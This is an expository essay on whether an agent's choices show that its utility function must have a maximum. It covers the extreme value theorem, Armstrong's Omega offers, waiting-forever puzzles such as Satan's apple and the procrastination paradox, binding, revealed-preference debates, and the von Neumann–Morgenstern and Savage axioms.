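# Do an agent's choices show that its utility function must have a maximum?

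## A utility function with no best option, and the argument against it

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) chooses, or ought to choose, among its options. Its standard tool is the utility function, which assigns numbers to options or outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The standard advice is to take the option with the highest number. But for some utility functions and some ranges of options, there is no highest number, so whatever the agent picks, another available option is better.

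One response is that no agent could have a utility function with no best option. On this view, the agent eventually does something, and what it does shows what it was maximising.

### The basic example

Suppose an agent has to pick a number t that is greater than 0 and at most 1. Its utility is U(t) = t if t < 1, and U(1) = 0.

Picking 1 is plainly a mistake, since every other number gives higher utility. Picking 0.9 is much better, but 0.95 is better than 0.9, and 0.975 is better again. In general, if t is below 1, then (1 + t)/2, the point halfway between t and 1, is better than t. It is larger than t by (1 − t)/2 and less than 1 by the same amount, so the agent avoids the penalty for picking 1. The agent can repeat this step as often as it likes, halving the distance to 1 each time without reaching it.

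The *option set*, or menu, is the collection of options open to the agent in one decision. Here it contains every number above 0 and up to 1, written (0, 1]. A *maximiser* is an option whose utility is at least that of every other option in the set (ties are fine, so a set can have several). The *supremum* is the least number that no available utility exceeds. In the example it is 1, because no option has a utility above 1, and for any lower number some option has a higher utility. For instance, 0.999 is too low because t = 0.9995 has a higher utility than that. When a set of utilities has a largest member, that member is the supremum. Here no option attains the supremum, so there is no maximiser, and U is *non-maximisable* on this option set.

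U is still a valid utility function. The *utility functions* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and decision-making, sets a strict standard: the agent must prefer outcomes with higher utilities to outcomes with lower ones "with no exceptions". U can meet this standard. Each option in the example leads to one certain outcome, and U gives each option a number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so U ranks every pair of options and never ranks them in a circle, even though no option ranks highest.

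### When a maximum has to exist

The extreme value theorem, in its textbook form, guarantees that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. Bounded means that the set lies between two finite numbers, and closed means that it includes every number its members come arbitrarily close to.

The theorem requires only upper semicontinuity, not full continuity. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at each point is never lower than the level that values at nearby points approach, so it may jump up at a point but not drop there.

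The proof starts with a sequence of options whose utilities approach the supremum. Because the set is compact, a subsequence converges to a point in the set. Because the function is upper semicontinuous, the utility at that point is at least the supremum. It cannot be higher, so the point is a maximiser.

The proof fails at its last step for the basic example. The options 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on converge to t = 1, which is in the option set but has utility 0. The utility function drops at the point where its maximum would have been, so it isn't upper semicontinuous.

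The option set isn't compact either, because it leaves out 0 but includes numbers arbitrarily close to 0. Adding t = 0 with utility 0 makes the set compact but still leaves no best option, so the missing 0 isn't what prevents a maximum. Raising U(1) to 1 or 2 removes the drop and makes t = 1 the best option, whether or not the set includes 0. (With U(1) = 2 the function still jumps, but upwards.) The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, since a function can have a maximum on a set that isn't compact.

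The lack of a maximum can also come from the set of options instead of the function. If we remove t = 1, U is continuous on all the remaining options, but the set no longer includes the point that its better and better options approach.

| Option set | Utility | Supremum | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 only | U | 0.9 | t = 0.9 |
| all t above 0, up to and including 0.9 | U | 0.9 | t = 0.9 |
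| all t above 0 and below 1 | U | 1 | none |
| all t above 0, up to and including 1 | U | 1 | none |
| all t above 0, up to and including 1 | U, but with U(1) raised to 2 | 2 | t = 1 |

Whether there is a best option therefore depends on both the utility function and the set of options. An agent with utility function U would always have a best option if it only chose from finite lists, since any finite list of numbers has a largest. Only an infinite set of options can lack a best one, and some people answer the puzzle by denying that a real agent ever faces such a set.

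"A utility function with no maximum" is thus shorthand for one with no maximum on the set of options in question. The shorthand is usually harmless, but it misleads when the question is whether an agent could *have* such a function, because the same function may have a maximum on one set of options and none on another.

### Why bounding the utility does not help

Some of the best-known cases like this involve unbounded rewards. Armstrong's *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* describes an offer from Omega, an imaginary being that can deliver whatever it promises. The agent names any natural number and receives that much utility. Whatever number n it names, n + 1 would have been better, because the possible utilities have no ceiling. A natural suggestion is that a sane utility function would have one.

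Armstrong then changes the offer. The agent names any real number r above 0 and receives 1 − r. Every answer gives less than 1, so the utilities now have an upper bound, but r/2 still gives more than r. Armstrong concludes that the problem comes from "unbounded options" and not unbounded utility: there are infinitely many options, and their utilities have no maximum. The phrase is a little loose, because the problem remains if Omega accepts only values of r between 0 and 1, which is a bounded range. If we set t = 1 − r, this restricted offer is the basic example without the option t = 1.

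A ceiling makes no difference because whether an option is a maximiser depends on the order of the utilities, not their size. Replacing each payoff n in the natural-number offer with 1 − 1/n keeps every payoff below 1 but preserves the order of the options, so there is still no best number to name.

Capping the payoffs, by contrast, creates a maximum only by changing what the agent wants. If every number from 100 upwards had a payoff of exactly 100, then 100 would be one of the best answers, but the agent would no longer prefer 200 to 100.

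A ceiling does limit how much better an agent could have done. An agent that names one millionth in the 1 − r offer could have gained less than a millionth more, while an agent that names a million in the natural-number offer could have had a billion, or any larger number. This difference may well matter to how an agent should choose, but neither agent had a best option.

In both offers, Omega compensates the agent for any utility it loses while deciding, such as from the time it takes to specify the number. Without this compensation, there can be a best answer. Suppose the agent must reach r by halving, so that it can name 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the effort of each halving reduces its utility by 0.01. Six halvings then leave it with 1 − 1/64 − 0.06, or about 0.924. Five leave it with about 0.919 and seven with about 0.922, so six is the best it can do. Armstrong's compensation clause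 cancels the loss from effort, so another halving always increases the agent's utility.

### The objection

The obvious reply to all of these cases is that no agent has such a utility function, because the agent will do *something*, and what it does shows what its utility function really is. We can call this the *revealed preference* objection, after the economists' term for inferring what an agent prefers from what it chooses and what it could have chosen instead.

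Suppose the agent in the basic example picks 0.9. An observer who took U to be its utility function now has something to explain, since 0.95 was on the menu and U ranks it higher. The objector's explanation is that the observer had the wrong function. The agent's *true utility function*, the one that is really its own and doesn't merely fit its behaviour, must be one on which nothing beats 0.9. Set out in steps, the argument is:

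1. The agent does something: it ends up with one option from the set.
2. What the agent does maximises its true utility function.
3. So its true utility function has a maximum on that set.
4. So the non-maximisable function was not its true utility function.

Steps 3 and 4 follow from the two premises. If the agent's act maximises its true utility function, then that function has a maximiser, the option the agent took. U has no maximiser on the set, so U is not the agent's true utility function. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject premise 1 or premise 2.

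Three claims cannot all be true: that U is the agent's true utility function, that the agent picks an option from the full set, and that its pick maximises its true utility function. The objector keeps the last two and rejects the first. But someone with independent reason to think that U describes what the agent wants can keep U, observe that the agent picked 0.9, and conclude that agents don't always maximise, treating the basic example as a counterexample to premise 2. The argument alone doesn't settle which claim to reject. That depends on how good the reasons for premise 2 are.

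The wiki's definition of a utility function is about what an agent prefers, while premise 2 is about what it does. When a best option exists, a simple rule connects the two, which is to take an option that nothing else beats. No option on the full menu of the basic example satisfies that rule, so an agent that picks anything has broken it. Premise 2 seems plausible at first because it is hard to see why an agent that always prefers 0.95 to 0.9 would take 0.9 when it could have had 0.95. But an agent that takes 0.9 may still prefer 0.95 to 0.9, and 0.975 to 0.95, and may agree that it could have done better. Premise 2 rules this out, but the definition by itself does not.

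The objection usually comes with the further claim that the agent's act shows *which* utility function is its true one. This claim is a separate premise, and it could be false even if the four steps were sound. Their conclusion is only that the function isn't U, which leaves open every function with a maximum at 0.9. One such function gives 1 to the option 0.9 and 0 to everything else. Another falls off gradually on either side of 0.9. A third gives every option the same number, so every option, including 0.9, is a maximiser.

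The strong form of the objection, that no such utility function can exist, is mathematically false, since U can be defined in one line. It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that whether U has a maximum depends on the menu. If an agent is offered 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and takes 0.9, it has chosen the option with the highest utility under U, and the objection gives no reason to deny that U is its utility function. If the same agent is then offered the full range up to 1 and takes 0.99, the objector has to hold either that U was never its utility function, even though it fitted the earlier choice, or that the agent acquired a new utility function when the menu grew.

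The weaker conclusion is that no agent that acts has such a function. The premises support at most a qualified version of this, that no agent's true utility function lacks a maximum on the set from which the agent is choosing. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with utility function U that never faces a set on which U lacks a maximum.

Even premise 1, that the agent does something, may fail when the options are times to act, because an agent that always prefers a slightly later time may never act. If physical limits leave every real agent with only finitely many options, then it does act, but U has a maximum on the options it actually had, so the objection has no utility function without a maximum to refute.

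The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that the act maximises the true utility function. How plausible this premise is depends on what makes a utility function an agent's own. An economist who uses the term for a summary of an agent's choices needs almost no further argument for the premise. A philosopher who uses it for the aims from which the agent reasons has to show that the premise holds even for an agent that knows there is no best option and settles for a good one.

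The claim that an observer can infer an agent's utility function from what it chooses raises two questions about evidence. How far do a few choices narrow down the possible functions? And do the agent's choices from small menus agree with the function that its choice from a large menu suggested? Programs with a written objective make both this claim and premise 2 harder to defend, since anyone can look up the objective without watching the program act. These programs also raise a practical doubt about the objection. A programmer who accepts that the agent's true utility function must have a maximum still has to write a function, and it is not obvious how to give it a maximum without making the agent behave stupidly.

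## An agent that waits forever

Premise 1 of the objection, that the agent does something, is easy to grant when the agent has to name a number. But if it is choosing when to act, it can put off acting every day, forever.

Suppose an agent has a resource that it can spend only once. Spending it on day n yields a utility of 1 − 1/2^n, and never spending it yields 0. Day 1 yields 0.5, day 2 yields 0.75, day 3 yields 0.875, and each further day halves the distance to 1. The agent lives forever, and there is no penalty for delay.

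The utilities are the same as in the basic example if we match day n with the number t = 1 − 1/2^n and "never" with t = 1. But instead of choosing once, the agent decides each day whether to spend the resource or keep it, and spending tomorrow is always better than spending today. An agent that goes by this comparison alone waits every day, so it never spends the resource and gets 0, the worst result available.

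### What the waiting shows

The objector can keep premise 1 true by counting "never" as an option, because the agent then ends up with something from the set over its whole life. By premise 2, its true utility function must rank "never" at least as high as every date.

But if the same agent can choose only between day 5 and never, it takes day 5, which yields about 0.97 instead of 0. If it has to spend the resource by day 100 or lose it, it spends it on day 100. Both choices follow from the original utilities, and an agent that liked "never" best would make neither. The objector could reply that a deadline changes what the agent wants, but the only reason to believe this is premise 2, which is the point in dispute.

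The whole-life reading also needs evidence that no observer can have. Suppose the agent has refused to spend the resource ten days in a row. This rules out a plan to spend it on any of those days, but it fits a plan to spend it on day 11 just as well as a plan never to spend it. An eleventh refusal would rule out day 11 but not day 12. If the agent spends the resource, the observer learns that the outcome was not "never", but no number of refusals can show that the agent will never spend it.

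Alternatively, the objector can look at one day at a time. Keeping the resource is an act, so the agent acts every day and premise 1 holds on each day. But "wait" isn't one of the options we gave a utility to. It leads to day 11, day 12 or never, depending on what the agent does afterwards.

### What waiting is worth

Each day, the agent chooses between spending the resource now and leaving the decision to its later self. If it will certainly spend the resource tomorrow, waiting is better. If it will certainly never spend it, waiting is worth 0 and spending now is much better.

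Most cases lie between these two. Suppose it is day 3, when spending the resource yields 0.875, and the agent thinks there is only a 0.8 chance that it will ever spend the resource if it waits. Spending yields less than 1 on every date, so waiting is worth less than 0.8. The agent should therefore spend the resource now, even though spending it on day 4 would yield more.

We can work out a similar limit for any day. Let p be the chance that the agent will spend the resource later if it waits today. Waiting is worth at most p, so the agent should spend now if p is no higher than today's utility. If it spends later, it gets at least tomorrow's utility, so waiting is better whenever p times tomorrow's utility is more than today's.

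| Day | Utility of spending now | Spend now if p is at most | Wait if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.933 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |

When p falls between the last two columns, the answer depends on how soon the agent expects to act. The longer the agent has waited, the more certain it must be that it will eventually act to justify waiting further. An agent that always puts the chance of eventually acting at 0.99 should stop waiting on day 7, when spending yields about 0.992.

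No agent in this situation can both predict its own behaviour correctly and take the better option every day. Let V(n) be the expected utility of reaching day n with the resource unspent. On day n the agent can get 1 − 1/2^n by spending, or V(n + 1) by waiting. If it always takes the better option, V(n) is at least as high as both. So V(n) is at least V(m) for every later day m, and V(m) is at least 1 − 1/2^m. Since this holds for every later day, V(n) must be at least 1. But an agent that predicts itself correctly can't expect that much, because spending on any day yields less than 1 and never spending yields 0.

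Randomising doesn't help, because the same argument applies to an agent that flips coins. So any agent that faces this case must mispredict what it will do, take the worse option on some day, or have some way to commit itself in advance. Giving up correct prediction or daily maximising would also remove the contradiction, so the objector can't use the proof alone to show that the utility function must be rejected.

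### Agents that always plan to act tomorrow

A nearly identical example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program interacts with its environment in cycles and receives a numerical reward in each one. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers an agent that gets no reward until it first switches from action a to action b. If it switches in cycle k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. An agent with a lifespan of m cycles does best to switch in cycle m, its last. The best time to switch gets later as m grows, so Hutter's agent for an unlimited lifespan never switches and gets nothing, although it could have had a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

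Hutter calls this the reward-maximising agent, but over an endless life, even switching in cycle 2 would give more reward than never switching. As a finite life gets longer, the best choice approaches never switching, yet never switching is one of the worst choices for an endless life.

Hutter also considers an agent that looks only a fixed number of cycles ahead. If it looks at the current cycle and the next one, it compares (k − 1)/k for switching now with k/(k + 1) for switching in the next cycle. The second is larger, so it plans to wait and switch then. It makes the same comparison and the same plan in every cycle, so it never switches.

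This agent waits because of its utilities and a false expectation about what it will do next. An observer who explained the waiting by the agent's utilities alone would conclude that it doesn't want the reward. To infer what the agent wants from what it does, the observer also has to know what it expects to do next.

Hutter explains that the standard remedy is to multiply rewards by a constant factor below 1 for each cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the agent does best to switch in cycle 4, and it keeps to this plan when cycle 4 arrives. Like a cap on the payoffs, this creates a maximum by changing what the agent wants, since a later reward now counts for less. Hutter notes another drawback: for any fixed discount factor, some tasks require the agent to look further ahead than it does.

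### Trumped and Satan's apple

Philosophers have studied the same kind of trap for human agents. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that perfectly rational agents can avoid sure losses by making binding commitments.

In their puzzle "Trumped", Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Afterwards he will return to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. The next evening God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts again. He accepts every offer and spends eternity in Hell. (Armstrong also discusses a deal of this kind.)

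Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. Then stopping after n days in Hell is worth 2n − n = n. Stopping a day later is always better, as in the timed example, but here the utilities have no upper bound.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Donald goes wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. They don't say which offers he should accept, because the story leaves out facts needed to decide that, such as whether God will return with another offer after a refusal and whether Donald knows the offers in advance.

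Their next puzzle, "Satan's apple", involves an agent who doesn't make Donald's mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. It seems that she should take any given piece. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra apple. But if she follows this reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and is expelled.

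Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to this case. The pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the apple. Each piece adds its size to Eve's utility, and expulsion subtracts 10. Satan offers all the pieces within two minutes by going faster and faster. Eve gets 1 − 10 = −9 if she takes every piece and 0 if she refuses them all.

If Eve has to decide on all the pieces at once, she has no best option. If she decides piece by piece, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that what she should do depends on how she expects her present choice to affect her later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her choice about each piece doesn't affect the others, she is rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets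 her expelled.

They try to make this conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers, one for each piece, who all want what is best for her and decide in separate cubicles. Adviser 37 can't influence the others. Whatever the others recommend, Eve is better off if adviser 37 recommends taking piece 37, and every other adviser is in the same position.

Eve's position is worse than that of the agent with the resource, because correctly predicting her own behaviour doesn't help her. If the agent with the resource foresees that it will wait forever, it has an excellent reason to spend today, which yields at least 0.5 instead of 0. But if Eve foresees that she will take every later piece, refusing the present one does her no good, because she will be expelled anyway.

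Small mistakes also affect the two cases differently. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve means to refuse every remaining piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one by accident, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. Such an accident helps the agent with the resource. Suppose it means to wait forever but has a chance h each day of spending the resource by accident. The chance that this first happens on day n is h(1 − h)^(n−1), and the agent then falls short of 1 by 1/2^n. Multiplying each shortfall by its chance and adding the results gives h/(1 + h), so the agent's expected utility is 1/(1 + h), or about 0.9999999 when h is one in ten million.

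This agent ends up with a date, so premise 1 is true of it, but the date is a matter of chance and doesn't show what the agent prefers. Lowering h raises the expected utility as long as h stays above 0, but at h = 0 the expected utility is 0.

### Binding

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's trouble comes from being unable to bind herself, or commit irrevocably to a future course of action. If she could bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she would eat nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden. Merely planning to stop there wouldn't help, because when Satan offered the next piece, she could change her mind and would have the same reason to take it as before. In their view, an agent isn't irrational for being unable to bind herself, but agents who lack this ability do worse in some situations.

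Meacham generalizes this view into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He thinks we should reject this principle. As he interprets binding, an agent who can bind herself has extra acts available. If Eve had these acts, she would face a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice in that problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in the original one. He compares the principle to saying that the agent would be fine in some other situation, which is true but doesn't help her in this one.

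A defender could reply that it is unfair to blame this theory, because no theory can do better for an agent who can't bind herself. Meacham agrees that this would be a good excuse if it were true, but he constructs a rule, *cohesive decision theory*, that avoids the problem. The rule tells the agent to evaluate complete strategies by her initial beliefs and desires, and then at each step to do what a best strategy prescribes. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do. Since Satan's apple has no best strategy, Meacham allows strategies whose value is close enough to the upper limit.

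His reply rebuts the claim that every theory *requires* an unbound Eve to bring about her own expulsion, but it doesn't guarantee that she avoids expulsion. As Meacham notes, cohesive decision theory only permits her to stop at some point, whereas some rival theories require her to stop if she has already planned to. Under cohesive decision theory, then, she could go on taking pieces.

Both sides of this dispute give Eve the same utilities whether or not she can bind herself, but that ability changes how many pieces she takes. If she can bind herself, she can take a million pieces and stop; otherwise she takes them all. An observer who inferred her utility function from her taking them all would conclude that she cares little about being expelled, when it is what she most wants to avoid.

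In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) analyse such cases as examples of *discontinuity at infinity*. Each choice in an infinite sequence seems reasonable, but the result of making them all is much worse than the level that the utilities were approaching. In the timed example, the utilities of later and later dates approach 1, but "never" has utility 0. For Eve, the utilities of taking more and more pieces also approach 1, but taking all of them gives her −9.

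They point out that this closely resembles having intransitive preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). Philosophers often argue that such preferences are irrational because they make an agent vulnerable to a *money pump*, in which a trader charges her a little for each swap until she is back where she started with less money. Eve's preferences are transitive, but a trader can do something similar to her. She would pay a little for each piece in turn, and once she had them all she would pay again to return to having none.

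An objector might take this as evidence that no rational agent has preferences like Eve's. Bartha and his co-authors are more cautious, since her preferences have no obvious defect. They examine several possible solutions, including binding and an account on which Eve revises her predictions about her own choices as she deliberates. They conclude that if these fail, money pump arguments are invalid. In that case, a trader's ability to exploit an agent wouldn't show that anything is wrong with its preferences.

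### Waiting forever when there is a best option

An agent can also wait forever when its utility function does have a maximum. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an example, the *procrastination paradox*, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when or by whom. The outcome is worth 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 if it never is, so pressing it on any day achieves the maximum. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

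The agent goes wrong by trusting its own future reasoning too much. Fallenstein and Soares study programs that change their own code only if they can prove that the change is safe. Suppose such a program assumes that whatever its successor can prove is true, and the successor uses the same proof system. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, this assumption lets the program prove false things, including that it is safe to keep putting off pressing the button. If the program instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. It therefore can't justify waiting, so it takes its default action and presses the button. However, it also can't justify changes to itself that are obviously safe.

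Giving each successor a different proof system doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories that extend ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard* models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, "the button gets pressed on some day" can be true even though it isn't pressed on day 1, day 2 or any other ordinary day.

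A reader commenting on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum post, explains the mistake more simply. Each step of the reasoning relies on a later one, and there is no last step to support the rest. In a finite universe, the last agent would have no successor to rely on, so it would press the button.

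## What a utility function is taken to be

Premise 2 of the objection, that what an agent does maximises its true utility function, might follow from the meaning of "the agent's utility function". Economists and philosophers use this phrase in at least three senses. It can mean a *summary* of the agent's actual choices, which gives each option the agent chose a number at least as high as that of any option it rejected. It can mean a *pairwise ranking*, which records how the agent would choose between any two options if those were the only two available. Or it can mean an *inner ranking*, a state of the agent's mind or mechanism that helps cause its choices.

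The three often agree, but they can differ in the basic example. Suppose the agent picks 0.9 from the full range. Any summary of this choice puts 0.9 at the top, alone or tied. But if the agent would take the larger of any two numbers below 1 when offered only those two, and would never take 1 when it had an alternative, its pairwise ranking has no top. And if it picked 0.9 because it wanted a number as close to 1 as possible and had to stop somewhere, its inner ranking has no top either.

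### Summaries of what the agent did

If a utility function is a summary of an agent's choices, premise 2 is true by definition. U gives 0.95 a higher number than 0.9, so it doesn't summarise a choice of 0.9 from a menu that included 0.95. In that case the objection is valid and its conclusion is true.

But someone who says that U is the agent's utility function probably means that the agent would take 0.95 over 0.9, or that it wants a number close to 1, rather than that U summarises this choice. Both claims could still be true after the agent picks 0.9. The objection refutes them only if "utility function" changes meaning partway through the argument.

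*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) distinguishes two claims about a man who joins a riot against the government. The first, that he would rather riot than not, is trivially true. It doesn't follow that he wants a change of government, because he may join only because he thinks it dangerous to stay out. Likewise, an agent that picks 0.9 when it could have had 0.95 doesn't thereby show that it likes 0.9 better.

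A summary of an agent's choices also gives little information about what the agent will do next. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings because she prefers the taste, but drinks tea before important meetings to stay calm. An observer who sees her only on ordinary mornings can perfectly summarise those choices with a function that always ranks coffee above tea. But the function is a wrong account of what produces her choices, and anyone who used it to predict what she drinks before an important meeting would be wrong.

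Many utility functions fit a single choice of 0.9. Some of them rank 0.5 above 0.2 and others don't, so that choice doesn't show whether the agent would take 0.5 over 0.2.

### The case for defining preference by choice

Economists who define preference by choice usually want a utility function to do more than summarize past choices. As Beck recounts, this approach began with a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility because many economists thought nobody could measure it. He tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that this was possible with further restrictions, and that consumers who satisfy them behave as if they had a utility function. Economists now fit utility functions to observed choices and use them to predict choices from menus they haven't observed, so a new choice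 can prove a function wrong.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a particularly strong defence of the approach in a 2008 paper on "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in that paper: that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally by treating the agent as maximising some objective function.

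This last claim resembles premise 2, but it is a rule for building models. An economist who follows it can always represent a pick of 0.9 by a function with its peak at 0.9. This is not evidence that the agent would have turned down 0.95 if offered a choice between the two.

The approach is attractive because choices are most of the evidence economists have. If preferences just are patterns in choices, economists don't have to infer a hidden state from them. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) defends a behavioural reading of preference. According to Beck, one advantage of Thoma's account is its generality, since economists can apply it without knowing what process leads to an agent's decisions. This would suit the objector, whose argument is meant to cover both people and machines. Beck replies that an account of preferences as mental states can be just as general if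 it identifies a preference by what the preference does in the agent and leaves open what it is made of.

Critics of the behavioural reading point out that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado, so it would be a mistake to infer that she likes spoonfuls of wasabi. Similarly, an agent might pick 0.9 because it believes 0.9 is the highest number on offer. Its pick then maximises U on the menu it thinks it has.

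Thoma accepts that economists need a "limited mentalism" about options, meaning that they have to describe the menu in a way that fits the agent's beliefs. She argues that they can still interpret preference as choice. Beck objects that economists also have to decide which of the features the agent believes in to include in the description. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if the agent's choice depends on whether the agent believes it is present. In Beck's view, these are just the features that the agent's preferences depend on, so the rule brings back the information about motives that interpreting preference as choice was supposed to avoid.

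Even if Thoma is right, her proposal helps the objector only with agents that are mistaken about their menu. An agent that knows it could have had 0.95 and takes 0.9 anyway has no false belief that would justify removing 0.95 from the description.

Another criticism is that preferences can't explain choices if they are nothing more than choices, because a choice can't cause itself. "The agent took 0.9 because it preferred 0.9" would then mean "the agent took 0.9 because it took 0.9". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this criticism assumes the wrong theory of explanation. She recommends the unificationist theory, on which we explain facts by showing that many of them fit a few patterns. A utility function that covers thousands of purchases could explain them in this way, but a function fitted to a single choice from one menu could not,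 because it doesn't unify multiple choices.

Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that Gul and Pesendorfer also misdescribe their own discipline. Schipper says standard economics meaningfully uses evidence other than choices, because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

### How the agent would choose between two options

A pairwise ranking includes choices that the agent would make but may never get to make. U describes every pairwise choice of the agent in our example. The agent's ranking is complete, meaning that it covers every pair, and transitive, but neither condition requires a top option.

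Whatever this agent picks from the full menu, there is another option it would have taken if offered only those two, so its pick can't maximise its pairwise ranking. Premise 2 is therefore false of every agent that has this ranking and picks something from the full menu. This argument assumes nothing about the agent's mind, so even a strict behaviourist who defines utility by pairwise choices has to accept it.

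The objector could deny that choices from pairs alone define preference. Beck describes a looser definition, on which an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X in some circumstances where Y is available. On this definition, our agent prefers 0.9 to 0.95, because it takes 0.9 from the full menu, and also prefers 0.95 to 0.9, because it takes 0.95 from the pair. The objector might conclude that the agent's preferences are inconsistent, or that they change with the menu. Neither conclusion shows that the agent has a true utility function with a maximum, which the objection was supposed to establish.

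Guala, a philosopher at the University of Milan, takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. He rejects the choice between behavioural and mental accounts. A disposition can exist without showing itself, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On this view too, an agent that takes 0.9 from the full menu can still be disposed to take 0.95 over 0.9.

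### Measuring utility with gambles

The two best-known constructions of a utility function also start from preferences between pairs. One comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). A LessWrong post, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, sets out its axioms, which concern an agent's preferences between gambles:

- The agent's preferences between gambles are complete and transitive.
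- If it prefers gamble A to gamble B, it also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, when it would get the same thing otherwise. This is the axiom of *independence*.
- If it prefers A to B, a small enough chance of getting some third gamble instead of either one doesn't reverse this preference. This is the axiom of *continuity*.

If an agent satisfies these axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

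We can find an agent's utilities by asking it to compare gambles with outcomes it would get for sure. Suppose the agent in the basic example ranks gambles by their expected U. We fix the scale by assigning a utility of 0 to its worst option, the number 1, and a utility of 0.9 to the number 0.9. The agent is indifferent between getting 0.45 for sure and a gamble with an even chance of 0.9 or the worst option. So the utility of 0.45 is half the utility of 0.9, which is 0.45.

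To measure an option better than 0.9, we put that option in the gamble. The agent is indifferent between getting 0.9 for certain and a gamble that gives 0.95 with probability 18/19 and the worst option otherwise. The utility of 0.95 must therefore be 0.9 divided by 18/19, which is 0.95. We can measure every option on the menu this way without finding a best one.

This agent satisfies all the axioms. Letting it choose a gamble doesn't give it a best option either. The expected utility of a gamble over finitely many options is an average of utilities below 1, so it is also below 1, and some number on the menu has a higher utility.

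The LessWrong post assumes, separately from the axioms, that the set of possible actions is finite, "so there is always at least one optimal action". Without this assumption, the axioms still yield a utility function, but they don't guarantee that some action maximises it.

One reader of the post asks why its title isn't "Why you *already* maximize expected utility". This reader suggests that someone who seems not to maximise is really maximising a less obvious function. Another reader replies that most people don't maximise the expected value of any function, because their preferences violate the theorem's conditions. For instance, people's preferences between the same gambles can change when someone describes the outcomes as losses instead of gains. The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its conditions, so we can't use it to show that every agent maximises something.

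### Savage's bound

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The agent compares *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every way the world might turn out. If it would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, for the same prize, it considers rain more likely than heads. Enough comparisons of this kind determine its probabilities, and comparisons between gambles then determine its utilities.

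Savage's axioms imply that utilities are bounded. To see why, suppose they have no upper limit. Then there are outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let act F yield the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on without end.

If we keep the first N prizes and replace all the others with an outcome of utility 0, each prize we kept contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, for a total of at least N. F is at least as good as this reduced act, so it is better than any certain outcome with a utility below N. Since we can make N as large as we like, the agent must prefer F to every certain outcome.

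Now let act G be the same as F but with a better first prize. The agent must prefer G to F. But Savage's last axiom, P7, implies that if F is at least as good as every outcome that G could yield, then F is at least as good as G. We have just seen that F is better than every certain outcome, so the agent can't prefer G to F. This contradiction shows that the utilities must have an upper limit. A similar argument shows that they have a lower one.

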